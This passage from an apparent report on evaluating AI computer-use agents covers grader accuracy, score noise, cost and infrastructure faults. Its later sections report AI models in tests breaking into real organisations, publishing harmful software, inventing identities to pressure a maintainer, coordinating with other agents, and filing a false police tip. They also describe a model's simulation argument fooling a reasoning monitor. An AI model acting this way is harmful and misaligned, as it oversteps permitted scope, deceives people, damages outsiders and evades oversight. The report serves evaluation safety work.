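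Checkpoints can cover an agent's progress through a task as well as the result. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divided 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals that the agent has to complete in order. People spent 5 to 20 hours per task labelling what each step of a run had achieved. GPT-5.6 Sol could judge all 305 runs for about $250. It was right 94.1% of the time about whether the agent had completed a subgoal, compared with 95.6% for a second person.

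The judge was much worse at recognising impossible subgoals. On a measure that gives equal weight to the two answers, possible and impossible, it scored 61.9%, compared with 91.6% for people. It called about 5% of subgoals impossible, while people called about 15% impossible. This is hard to judge because a missing menu option might always be in a submenu that nobody has opened. But an evaluator who relies on such a judge will count some impossible tasks as failures by the agent.

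### People as judges

All these studies measure automatic graders against human verdicts, which also contain errors. When Rosset and colleagues showed annotators the Universal Verifier's reasoning, the annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts on outcomes, nearly always from success to failure, because they had missed something. Some may have just deferred to a confident explanation. Rosset and colleagues also rechecked 30 runs that *AgentRewardBench*'s experts had called successes and judged 8 of them failures under their own guidelines. The close agreement between Akkil and colleagues' two judges suggests that clear written criteria help.

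Another approach is to have the person who set the task judge whether it was done. In *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), users write their own tasks and choose a Windows or Ubuntu desktop in the cloud. Two anonymous agents attempt the task on identical machines, and the user watches both recordings, picks a winner and marks each attempt as correct or not. After filtering, the platform had 2,201 votes on 12 agents, cast by 1,058 users, most of whom it had paid.

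The arena's ranking differs from OSWorld's. CoAct-1, an agent that writes code and calls other tools, led the repaired OSWorld in July 2025 with 60.8%, compared with 43.9% for Claude Sonnet 4. In the arena, Claude Sonnet 4 came first and CoAct-1 fifth. The gap in their ratings implies that users would prefer Claude Sonnet 4 about two times in three, although CoAct-1's rating is based on only 110 votes.

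Correctness influenced votes most, but users also rewarded partial progress and recovery from mistakes. Agents that asked the user one or two questions won more often than those that asked none or many. Operator ranked above CoAct-1 even though users marked 37.4% of its attempts correct, compared with 41.8% for CoAct-1. Votes therefore reflect satisfaction as well as success. They also depend on what the recording shows, and some of CoAct-1's errors happened in tool calls that never appeared on the screen.

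The arena changed the tasks as well as the judges, so the new ranking doesn't prove that OSWorld's graders were wrong. Its users wrote short, vague requests, often with no single right answer. When the researchers split 1,000 of these tasks by their similarity to OSWorld's, the agents ranked differently in the two groups, even though users had judged both. To isolate the effect of the graders, someone would have to show users recordings of agents attempting OSWorld's tasks and compare their verdicts with the automatic ones.

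## Noise, repeated runs and cost

An agent that scores 60% on a benchmark today may score 55% tomorrow, even if the grader makes no mistakes. To tell whether the difference is more than noise, an evaluator needs to know what can change a score and repeat the test often enough to measure that variation. On a long benchmark, each repetition can cost thousands of dollars.

### Four reasons why a score changes

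The model itself behaves differently from run to run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) reports on 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks, using three models and two scaffolds. Scores based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the run chosen. Even at temperature zero, the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) exceeded 1.5 points. A published improvement of two or three points may therefore be luck.

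The choice of tasks also adds uncertainty. The 108 tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* stand for a much larger range of computer work, and a different 108 would have produced a different score. If they were a random sample, the best agent's 20.6% would be compatible with a true rate between about 13% and 28%. Repeating the same tasks removes little of this uncertainty, so the evaluator needs more tasks. The problem is smaller when comparing two agents on the same tasks, because an unusually hard selection lowers both scores.

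Infrastructure failures also change scores, sometimes without anyone noticing. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks and often reached model providers' request limits. If an agent doesn't retry a refused request or report the error, it fails, and the test records a wrong answer.

Finally, runs made close together share the same conditions. A travel site may be slow all afternoon, or a model's provider may be overloaded. The model can also change between batches of runs. Together AI, a company that hosts open models, began serving a newer version of DeepSeek R1 under the old name on the day it came out.

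### Why nine passes in one afternoon are not enough

A pass is one run of every task in a benchmark, and a session is a batch of passes under the same conditions. If a slow website lowers an agent's score by three points throughout a session of nine passes, averaging the scores partly cancels out the model's lucky and unlucky runs. The average is still three points too low, because the slow website affects all nine passes.

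For D sessions with R passes in each,

variance of the average score = (session variance ÷ D) + (pass variance ÷ (D × R))

Variance is the square of the standard deviation. The session variance is how much conditions move the score between sessions, and the pass variance is how much passes differ within a session. Extra passes in the same session raise R, which shrinks only the pass term.

Suppose the standard deviation is 3 points between sessions and 4 points between passes within a session. Nine passes in one session give a variance of 9 + 16/9, or about 10.8, and a typical error of about 3.3 points, which is the square root of the variance. Three passes in each of three sessions give a variance of 9/3 + 16/9, or about 4.8, and an error of about 2.2 points. Nine sessions of one pass each reduce the error to about 1.7 points. Even a thousand passes in a single session would leave an error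 of about 3 points.

Using a single session also makes the result look more precise than it is. The session's nine scores would differ only by the pass variation, so the evaluator would calculate an error of 4/√9, or about 1.3 points, when the real error is 3.3. She couldn't detect the mistake from her data, because she can't estimate the variation between sessions from one session.

The formula assumes that conditions in one session don't affect the next. Three sessions during the same week-long outage provide little more information than one. If the sessions are months apart, the websites or the model may have changed, and the average would then combine results from different tests.

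An evaluator comparing two agents can alternate between them in the same session, as the Toyota team did in its robot trials, so that conditions affecting both equally cancel out. With the same standard deviations and nine passes per agent, the error in the difference between their scores would be about 1.9 points, compared with about 4.6 points if she tested one agent on Tuesday and the other on Wednesday. However, the conditions may not affect both agents equally. For example, a slow site does more harm to an agent that is close to its time limit.

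### Noise in sealed code tests

Sealed code tests don't depend on slow websites, but their results are still noisy. Anthropic began the work in *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* after its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a command-line benchmark, did not match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors.

The main cause was how Anthropic enforced limits on memory and processing power. The benchmark recommends an amount of each for every task. Container software has one setting for the amount it reserves for a container and another for the limit at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a momentary rise in memory use could end a run. The leaderboard's provider let containers temporarily exceed the recommended amount.

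Anthropic then tested six resource settings with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. Tripling the limit reduced infrastructure failures from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks but did not clearly change the score, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. With no limit, infrastructure failures fell to 0.5% and the score was 6 points higher than under the strict setting.

That gain came partly from methods that had been impossible before. In one statistics task, some models start by installing many large data-analysis packages. Under the strict memory limit, the container runs out of memory before the model has written any code. Other models write the mathematics from scratch, which needs much less memory. The limit therefore affects both how often the equipment fails and which models do well.

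Repeating the runs would not average out this difference, because a laboratory with small containers would score lower every time than one with large containers. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. In an experiment with 227 problems, each run ten times, giving containers five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

Anthropic recommends publishing both settings and leaving a gap between them. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a kill limit of three times the recommended amount removed most of the crashes without making the test noticeably easier. The company advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points until evaluators document and match their settings. Its staff have also noticed that success rates change with the time of day, probably because providers respond more slowly when they are busy. They haven't measured this session effect, but they suggest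 running tests at several times of day and on several days.

Infrastructure problems can also reduce the number of tasks an evaluation covers. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models.

### Adding faults on purpose

Evaluators can also study failures by causing them. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) puts a proxy, a program that relays network traffic, between an agent and the websites in an existing test. The proxy keeps one encrypted connection to the agent and another to the website, so it can read and alter pages before they reach the agent. The evaluator chooses the type of fault and when it occurs, for example on the first visit to a page or on every third, and doesn't have to change the agent's or the benchmark's code.

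Kara and colleagues simulated network and server errors on two benchmarks with replica websites, WebArena and REAL, and on the live websites of WebVoyager. Each benchmark had its own agent, and all the agents used GPT-4o. The network error delayed the page for ten seconds and then showed an error message. The server error returned code 500, meaning something went wrong on the website's side. A person would probably refresh the page after either error.

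| Benchmark | No added fault | Network error | Server error |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| REAL | 17.0% | 4.5% | 7.1% |
| WebVoyager | 42.0% | 2.0% | 30.0% |

With faults, the WebArena agent mostly quit early, averaging only about 3 steps per task compared with 12.6 without them. WebVoyager's agent handled server errors better because its scaffold sends it to Google when a page fails, but this helps little when the whole connection seems to be down.

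Kara and colleagues then added an instruction to refresh the page after a temporary error. On WebArena this raised the score to 7.1% with network errors and 9.0% with server errors, still below the original 12.4%. On REAL it helped with server errors but not with network errors. The results table shows the WebVoyager score recovering to 41% with both types of error, although the paper's text describes a far smaller gain for server errors.

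These drops don't predict how much worse an agent would do on the real web, because the evaluator decides how often the faults occur. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones may recover better. The method is useful because it lets an evaluator give every agent the same fault at the same point and compare how well they recover. On a live site, the evaluator would have to wait for a fault, and it might not affect all the agents.

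### Whose failure was it?

When faults are not deliberate, the evaluator has to identify them afterwards. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenWebRL*, needed to do this automatically because they trained small web agents on live websites and collected about 54,000 runs. Counting a crashed browser as the agent's failure would discourage behaviour that had nothing wrong with it.

Their software therefore labels every run by how it ended. Some labels describe what the model did: it finished, ran out of steps, wrote too long a reply or repeatedly produced actions in the wrong format. Others describe infrastructure failures: the browser failed during a step, the sandbox failed, or the run never started properly. The software also records response times, memory use and error messages, and it can exclude runs with infrastructure failures from training. If a website repeatedly can't be reached,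 the software can add it to a list of sites to avoid.

A label shows how a run ended but not always why. An agent that spends its last twenty steps in front of a CAPTCHA gets the same "out of steps" label as one that is lost in a menu. Yang and colleagues read 100 failed Online-Mind2Web runs that they had made without a paid browser service that solves CAPTCHAs. They attributed 51 failures to access problems or the environment, 27 to reasoning or missing knowledge, 13 to misread pages or misplaced clicks, and 9 to unclear tasks or wrong grading. In many of the 51, the agent had been following a reasonable plan.

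A fault found in a failed run may not have caused the failure. In the logs of three benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues found at least one obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. Some of those agents might have failed anyway for another reason. To find out, the researchers would have had to save the state of each run at the point of failure, correct the fault and continue from there, which they couldn't afford to do. On a live website, the evaluator usually can't save that state at all.

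### When a second attempt is fair

A retry is fair when the fault would have spoiled the run for any agent. Examples are a machine that doesn't start, a disk image that fails to download or an outage at the model's provider. The evaluator should repeat the whole run from a fresh starting state and allow every agent the same number of retries. As with blocked runs, she has to set the rule before the test and apply it to successes as well as failures.

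When a single request to the model is refused, an evaluator can often resend it and continue the run. Resending gives the agent no new information. Restarting the whole run helps the agent more, because it may make better choices the second time.

Repeating a run after a fault favours the agent if its own behaviour helped cause the fault. If an agent exhausts the container's memory by installing unnecessary software, another attempt lets it pick a lighter method. Temporary website errors are harder to classify. Users need agents that can refresh a page, and an evaluator who repeats every run with a server error stops testing that skill. A reasonable rule is to count the run if the fault cleared while the agent still had time to recover, and to repeat it if the website stayed down.

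The most generous rule is to retry every failure. The main agent in *OpenWebRL* averaged 68.4% on three live benchmarks with one attempt per task, but more than 90% when one success in four attempts was enough. The higher figure is useful to someone who can check four results and keep the best, but it would overstate the success rate of an agent that gets only one attempt, such as when booking a flight.

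Leaving out spoiled runs instead of repeating them can also raise a score. Suppose a test machine has a 0.1% chance of crashing in any minute. Crashes will spoil about 1% of ten-minute runs but 16% of three-hour runs. Long tasks tend to be the hardest, so leaving out these runs makes the test easier. In *OSWorld 2.0*, the models in one comparison completed none of the tasks that would take a person more than 163 minutes. Repeating a run until it finishes keeps such tasks in the test but still favours quick attempts, since they are less likely to be interrupted by a crash. Evaluators should therefore limit retries and report the runs that never finished.

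### The bill for one pass

*OSWorld 2.0* shows how long a single run of a benchmark can take. With one action per step, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task, or about 34,000 across all 108 tasks. If each call took 10 seconds, running the tasks one after another would take about 95 hours, including 29 hours for the scaffold's three-second pause after each action.

Using 50 machines, the most the repaired OSWorld can use at once, would cut the time to about two hours at best. In practice it would take longer, because 108 tasks don't divide evenly among 50 machines and a single run of 500 calls lasts 83 minutes. Parallel runs also put the whole pass into one session, whereas a pass spread over four days would average out some of the changes in conditions. An evaluator who saves time with more machines therefore has more reason to repeat the test on other days.

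The paper puts the cost of Claude Opus 4.7 at about $35.80 per task. The table uses that figure for the model fees and hypothetical figures for the other costs.

| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model fees | 108 tasks at $35.80 | $3,866 |
| Machines | 95 hours at $0.40 an hour | $38 |
| Repeating spoiled runs | 5% of runs | $195 |
| Checking failures | 93 runs, 10 minutes each, at $100 an hour | $1,550 |
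| Setting up the benchmark | One person-week at $100 an hour | $4,000 |

The first pass would cost about $9,650 and each later one about $5,650, so nine passes would cost about $55,000. Machines are by far the cheapest item, although the table leaves out storage, the models that act as judge and simulated user, and the service that routes the benchmark's web traffic through home internet addresses.

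By the paper's figures, model fees for one pass are about $260 with MiniMax M3, $2,750 with GPT-5.5 and $8,200 with Claude Opus 4.8 using single actions. An evaluator with $10,000 for fees could make 38 passes with MiniMax M3 but only one with Claude Opus 4.8, so the best models may end up with the least certain scores.

Other benchmarks are much cheaper. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or less than $2 per run. The average cost of evaluating an agent ranged from $13 on ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, to more than $450 on Online-Mind2Web. The scaffold made a large difference on Online-Mind2Web, where GPT-5 cost $171 with the SeeAct scaffold and Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 with Browser Use, although their scores were within two points of each other.

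Even so, cost limited what they could test. They left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online-Mind2Web because they estimated that it would cost about $20,000, and they ran most evaluations only once. They also spent about $1,000 on customer-service tests, then had to discard all the results after finding that the benchmark's official scaffold showed the model examples from the test itself. Providers' spending limits can also be an obstacle. In 2025, Anthropic's default limit was $5,000 a month even for its highest tier of customers, which is less than the cost of one pass of OSWorld 2.0 with Claude Opus 4.8.

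Staff time is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear on a provider's invoice. Kapoor and colleagues report that setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week. Their shared software reduced this to hours, but building it was a large project. A fault in an outside company's logging tool also took months to resolve. Live tests add the work of maintaining accounts, updating tasks and examining blocked runs.

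Spreading the passes over several days is one of the less expensive ways to reduce error. With the hypothetical standard deviations used earlier, three sessions of three passes on separate days have a third less error than one session of nine. The model fees are the same. The extra expense is mostly staff time, because someone has to start the test and check the equipment on three days instead of one.

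### Shared standards and logs

Much of the set-up work is repeated because each testing platform connects to benchmarks in its own way. *CUBE* (Lacoste, Gontier and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common standard that would let a benchmark's developers prepare it once for every platform. Connecting 20 benchmarks to 5 platforms separately would require up to 100 pieces of software, while a shared standard would require 25.

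The standard's most useful tool for controlling noise is a scripted agent, a program that is certain to solve a few test tasks without using a language model. Every benchmark must include the program and its tasks. If the program fails, the model can't be the cause. An evaluator can run it at the start of each session to catch a broken machine or a bad reset before paying any model fees. A separate stress test checks that resets work repeatedly, that parallel runs don't affect each other and that the benchmark stays within its stated memory and storage limits.

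A scripted agent is less useful on live websites. A site redesign would break the agent, which would alert the evaluator to the change, but someone would then have to rewrite the script. If the scripted agent succeeds, the evaluator knows that the site was working and did not block it, but the site may still block an agent that behaves differently.

CUBE also has a public registry that lists each benchmark's version, licence, hardware needs and test results. It includes a "reproducibility journal", where people can record how the same reference agents score over time and on different equipment. If an unchanged agent's score fell in several laboratories at once, the benchmark or something it depends on would probably have changed.

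So far this is more a plan than a working resource. In June 2026, the registry's page for *OSWorld* had no journal entries. It listed the benchmark's status as "degraded", gave a limit of one task at a time and showed that the stress test had not yet run. Entries are also voluntary and unverified. OSWorld's history suggests that this will be a problem, since users who found faults often fixed them privately. Lacoste and colleagues acknowledge that platforms have little reason to adopt the standard until many benchmarks use it, and that benchmark developers have little reason to use it until platforms do.

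Full logs are more useful than a list of scores. Kapoor and colleagues published the records of all their runs, and an automated search of such records exposed the leaked test examples. For repeated tests, a log should give the time of every run, its session, how it ended, any retries and what it cost. Another group can use this information, but not an average score alone, to estimate the session and pass variances separately and decide how many days of testing it needs.

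## Harm to people and systems outside the test

Full logs also show what an agent did to people outside the test. In July 2026, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 earlier runs and found that Claude had broken into the computers of three organisations during tests of its hacking skills. Anthropic had reached two of them by the end of the month, and neither had noticed the break-in.

Some side effects are part of the task, as when an agent books a hotel room and takes it off sale. Others come from the set-up, such as the GitHub notifications that some MCPMark users sent by accident. The most serious ones happen when an agent goes beyond the test's scope, the set of permitted targets, actions and network addresses. In a sealed code test, the evaluator hardly needs to state the scope, because the agent can't reach anything outside it.

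An agent can reach people and systems outside the test in three ways. The evaluator may believe the test is sealed when she has left an internet connection open by mistake. She may grant access on purpose but not make clear what the agent may do with it. Or the agent may break out of a sandbox she thought was secure. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test through a previously unknown software flaw and entered Hugging Face's systems.

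### A connection left open by mistake

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes failures in capture-the-flag exercises, in which the evaluator hides secret data, the flag, in an invented company's network and the agent has to break in and find it. Developers use the exercises to learn how much damage a model could do in the wrong hands. To measure its full ability, they switch off the filters that block hacking in the public product, so outsiders depend heavily on the sandbox for protection.

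An outside company, Irregular, built the environments. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, machines in the exercise were connected to the internet, and neither company knew. The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

Six runs affected outsiders. In four of them, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag, then came across a real company with the same name as the fictional one. It broke in and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In one of these runs, it also appears to have deleted a user's account.

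In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software. It stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used login details from that system to get into the company's database. In the sixth run, the environment automatically shut down the target machine after 24 hours. An unreleased research model then looked for a replacement, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into another company's systems. It stopped after identifying the company as real.

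Anthropic's search had also missed some runs. In August, while gathering records for outside reviewers, the company found a fourth incident, which it describes in its assessment of 9 September. The incident took place in January, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. The model recognised this and tried to end the run, but a fault in Anthropic's scaffold stopped the command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times. During the same run, it broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information.

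Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records of tests and training and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no other incidents as severe as these four. Seven harmful runs are a tiny share of the total, but developers run so many tests that even rare failures will happen.

OpenAI's models also broke into a real website during a test with Irregular, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). As in Anthropic's case, someone had left the internet connected by mistake, and the site had the same name as the fictional company. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the incidents as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations. When several developers buy tests from one supplier, the same fault can affect them all.

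### Access granted without clear limits

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave its agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August 2026, covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise by seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations.

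| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It invented several online identities and used them to press the project's maintainer, who approves changes, to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledges that in several cases only people's vigilance prevented it.

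AISI had not told the agents to avoid contacting real people, because earlier models had not seemed to need this instruction. Some prompts also contained a mistake that led the agent to conclude that it had to go beyond the intended task to solve the exercise. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, since agents in other runs went out of scope even with the right instructions.

The runs also affected each other. One agent left public messages on GitHub for other agents working on the same exercise, with instructions for using accounts it had created. Later agents found the messages and used the accounts. AISI ran its agents in isolated virtual machines, but resetting a virtual machine doesn't remove an account on GitHub. The evaluators didn't know these accounts existed, unlike the seeded accounts in the invoice example. The nine Mythos 5 runs are therefore not independent observations,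 and the 21% they represent is a poor estimate of how often the model would behave this way in a properly reset test.

Models can also cause harm outside hacking exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) lists four kinds of misconduct on real websites, including submitting forms and getting around restrictions on paid data. Anthropic considers these much less severe than the earlier incidents and describes their impact as minimal.

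In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, it landed on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and used the tip form to report that it might have seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

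The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. That was fortunate, because the evaluators had no way to withdraw it. Any benchmark that sends agents to random live pages could produce the same error, even if every task looks harmless when written.

### Faulty tests or reckless models?

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, which is how reliably a model acts as its developers intend. Claude had been told to find a flag and falsely assured that it was offline, so Anthropic thought Claude had arguably been reasonable to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos also saw the incidents mainly as failures of containment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* put more emphasis on the behavior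 of the models, which had kept going after a problem came up in their reasoning.

By September, Anthropic had moved towards the second view. It still blamed the open connection, but it also blamed two faults in the models: biased reasoning, which meant interpreting evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and recklessness, which meant pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also said its July claims about what Claude believed were too strong, because they were based only on what Claude had written.

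The new evidence came mostly from replaying parts of the recorded runs. Researchers restarted a model at a chosen point, changed what it had seen and counted how often it still took the harmful action. They also took each piece of evidence from Mythos 5's run and showed it separately to other copies of the model. These copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly said this about only 1% of them.

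Changing the model's stated belief had little effect on its behaviour. Just before the point where Mythos 5 committed to publishing the harmful software, researchers added evidence that the internet was real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45%, about as often as before. This is hard to explain if the false prompt was the only cause. Telling the model bluntly that the machine was on the public internet did stop the original plan, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to carry it out.

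The results for Opus 4.7 fit the operational explanation better. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed the organisers had arranged for it to be a target. In replays, it acted against the company about 69% of the time. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced this to about 23%, and a direct note from the person running the test reduced it to zero. The unreleased model seemed to behave best because it stopped on its own, but this may have been luck. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

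Most of these replays begin in the middle of a run in which the model has already done something wrong, and a model may tend to continue what it has started. The percentages therefore don't measure the chance that a new run would go wrong. Language models graded most of the results, and Anthropic could not check them all by hand.

AISI reached similar conclusions about its own incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in a simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid arguments that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when researchers asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies showed the same problems less prominently. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour just because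 the model wrote that it was in a simulation.

The two explanations are compatible. Anthropic still believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as planned, and the replays suggest that a more careful model would have done less damage without that isolation. Testers should still put isolation first, because they don't yet know how the model behaves and so can't rely on its good behaviour to protect other people. AISI (2026) takes the same position in a post accompanying the investigation.

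Most of this evidence comes from organisations examining their own mistakes. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four of its incidents. METR can see records from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend it. AISI also announced that it planned a METR review and was still working out what the review would cover.

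### What each safeguard would have caught

On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) set out rules for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with weaker safeguards. AISI has made similar changes. The table gives a rough judgement of how the main measures would have worked in each case.

| Measure | Anthropic's four hacking-test incidents | AISI's exercise | The false police tip |
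|---|---|---|---|
| Verified network isolation | Would have prevented them | Would have prevented it, but AISI wanted internet access | Would have prevented it, but also the test |
| Scope stated as instructions | Might have prevented some | Might have reduced the number | Probably, if the instructions had covered forms |
| Check that the task is solvable | Would have missed targets that failed during the run | Would have caught the faulty prompts | Not relevant |
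| Live monitoring | Would probably have stopped them | Could have stopped them sooner | Only if it acted before the form was sent |

Anthropic now wants hacking tests to have no outside connection by default, except to the model itself, and wants evaluators to verify this before every evaluation. The research model got online through the machines it had been told to attack, so evaluators have to test the connection from every machine the agent might control, not just its own.

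If a test needs the internet, the evaluator can limit which addresses the agent can reach. AISI is building such controls into its hacking exercises and already had them in its other evaluations. A list of permitted websites may still allow too much, because an agent that can download a tool from GitHub may also be able to post there. The evaluator also has to block logging in, uploading and sending messages unless the task requires them.

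Neither measure protects against a flaw in the sandbox itself. Anthropic therefore asks its partners to let the model try to escape before the real test, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. If the model succeeds, it should stop and report the escape.

Anthropic recommends telling the model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction remains valid if somebody misconfigures the network, whereas the claim becomes false and the model has to work out what is going on. The evaluator should also list the permitted targets and actions.

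Instructions work less well as a run goes on. In replays of the Mythos 5 run, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped immediately 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but 55% of the time if it had taken one turn since then and 40% if it had taken three. Without a reminder, it never stopped. The original run lasted nearly 1,900 actions, so a single sentence at the beginning might have had little effect by the end. Such a sentence might also have kept the model from going out of scope in the first place, but these replays don't test that. Repeating the scope throughout a run is easy, though it makes the test slightly less like ordinary use.

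The police tip shows why a list of prohibited actions is a weak way to define scope. Anthropic had thought of logins and purchases but not of tip forms. Prohibiting all submissions except on pages the evaluator had approved would have been safer. According to PyTorchKR's Korean-language summary of the report (2026), Anthropic thinks clearer limits might have prevented some of the October cases, but points out that users give agents vague tasks every day. An evaluator who removes all ambiguity from a test will not find out how the agent handles vague tasks.

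**Solvable tasks.** An agent that can't complete a task as intended may look for another way. Before a test, the evaluator can have a person or a scripted agent, like the one CUBE requires, complete the task within its scope. This check would have exposed AISI's faulty prompts if it had used exactly the same prompts as the agents. It would not have helped when the research model's target shut down after 24 hours, or when Opus 4.6 disabled its own target, so the scaffold also needs to check during the run that the target still works, and end the run if it doesn't.

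Agents should also have a working command for ending a task, and the one in January didn't work. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an added rule that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed and it gave a valid reason. In replays that started when its target went down, the model quit within four turns every time. Under the original conditions it quit in 5.5% of replays, although those started at a different point.

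**Live monitoring.** AISI's agents were active from 25 to 28 July before general security software detected unusual traffic. Staff shut down all the runs within an hour. Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. Reviewing logs the next morning would have been faster in both cases, but still too late to stop the software on PyPI, which did its damage in an hour.

Anthropic tested several monitors on records of its incidents. A new monitor that checks actions in real time and can block them caught the harmful behaviour reliably. The hacking filters in the publicly released Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents reported in July. But a monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 run because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Evaluators should therefore compare the agent's actions and network traffic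 with the permitted scope, whatever reasons the agent gives.

A monitor that ends runs also affects the score. If it stops an agent for contacting a forbidden address, the evaluator has to decide whether to count the run as a failure or exclude it. Excluding it would inflate the scores of agents that break the rules most often when they are struggling. A false alarm is more like an infrastructure failure, so the evaluator can fairly repeat the run.

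### Telling the people affected

Unlike the 153 beginners in the biology trial, the software maintainer in AISI's test and the users whose data Opus 4.7 downloaded hadn't agreed to take part. They couldn't protect themselves from a test they didn't know about, so the evaluator should tell them quickly what happened, what the agent took or changed, and how to undo it.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped its hacking tests the same day. On 27 July it contacted Irregular and the three organisations, although it was still trying to reach one of them. Anthropic acted quickly once the review had started, but the earliest of the three incidents dated from April. AISI told GitHub before publishing its report, and the two worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted.

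The Philadelphia police learned of the false tip of 18 July only when Anthropic contacted them on 7 October, nearly twelve weeks later, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They called the delay unacceptable and said companies must take all appropriate steps to keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. Anthropic notified every government agency involved in its October cases and briefed the White House.

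Lawmakers and regulators have to decide what companies must report and when. The EU's AI Act already requires reports of serious incidents, and OpenAI has asked the US Congress to require prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls. That wording might not cover the police tip, since anyone could use the form. The Next Web points out that such duties begin only when a company knows about an incident. Anthropic learned of its first three incidents only because it reviewed old runs, and it later scanned 481 million records to check for more. A company that doesn't look for incidents may therefore never have to report them. Requiring companies to keep and review the logs of risky tests would close this gap, but it would be expensive for a small laboratory.

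An evaluator can notify the owners of affected systems more easily if her logs record every outside address that an agent contacts, because she can then identify the owners without reconstructing the run. If the agent identifies itself and gives a contact address on each visit, a website's owner can also report a problem to her. These details would have helped the two companies in Anthropic's case only if they had noticed the visits.

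### What a test loses without the internet

In July, Anthropic stopped only its hacking tests, which were running again with new protections by the end of August. On 9 October it went further, announcing that it had turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". AISI has made a narrower change. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests, and staff now have to justify granting it.

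How much a test loses by cutting off internet access depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. A test of whether an agent can repair a program loses little, since the evaluator can supply the necessary software and documentation on a local server. A hacking test may lose more, because criminals have internet access, and an agent that fails without it may still be dangerous. If the evaluator hasn't stored a tool that the agent would have downloaded, she may underestimate what the agent can do.

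Tests of web agents lose the most from being cut off from live sites, which WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web need to run as designed. Replicas are safer, but they don't show how agents respond to redesigned pages and real refusals. An evaluator could compromise by letting agents read live pages but not submit anything. That would have stopped the false tip, and many information-gathering tasks would still work. It would not have stopped every October case, because Claude also got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. Bookings and purchases require agents to submit something, so to test those the evaluator needs an account and a website whose owner has agreed to the test.

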